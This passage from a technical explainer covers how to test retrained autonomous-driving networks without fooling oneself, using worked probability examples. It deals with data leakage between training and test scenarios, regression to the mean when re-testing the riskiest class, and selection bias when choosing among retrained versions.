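An increase in risk in one class can also cancel the gain in another, as in the earlier example, where retraining removed class D's failures but doubled class B's violation probability. Mixing old data with the new makes forgetting less likely, but developers still have to test the other classes.

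### Why the final test needs fresh scenarios

A network that passes a test on a scenario it was trained on, or on a slightly changed version, may only have memorised the original. Two ten-second segments from the same drive may show the same street, weather and cyclist, so splitting the segments at random can put near-copies in both the training and the test data. Bronstein and colleagues avoided this by taking their test segments from a different period than the training data. They also trained the difficulty model on data collected more than six months before the planner's data. Zeng and colleagues separated their training and test scenes by recording period or by map.

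Reusing the tests that identified the riskiest class as a baseline can mislead developers, even if the network never trains on them. Suppose 100 classes each have a violation probability of 0.001 and developers run 1,000 tests in each. They should expect one violation per class, but there is an 85% chance that at least one class will have four or more. If they choose that class, retrain the network without improving it and run 1,000 fresh tests, they will see one violation on average, which looks like a reduction of at least 75% from the original count.

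Developers can avoid this error by running the old and new versions on the same fresh scenarios. In this example, both would average one violation, so the apparent improvement would disappear.

Choosing between retrained versions creates the same problem. Suppose developers train ten versions, all with a violation probability of 0.0002 in class C, and test each on its own random set of 50,000 night crossings. Each version is expected to have ten collisions, but there is an even chance that at least one will have five or fewer. If the developers release the version with the fewest collisions and use that count as its risk estimate, they could easily understate its risk by half. They need a new set of night crossings to estimate the risk of the chosen version, and they should not use the results to choose again.
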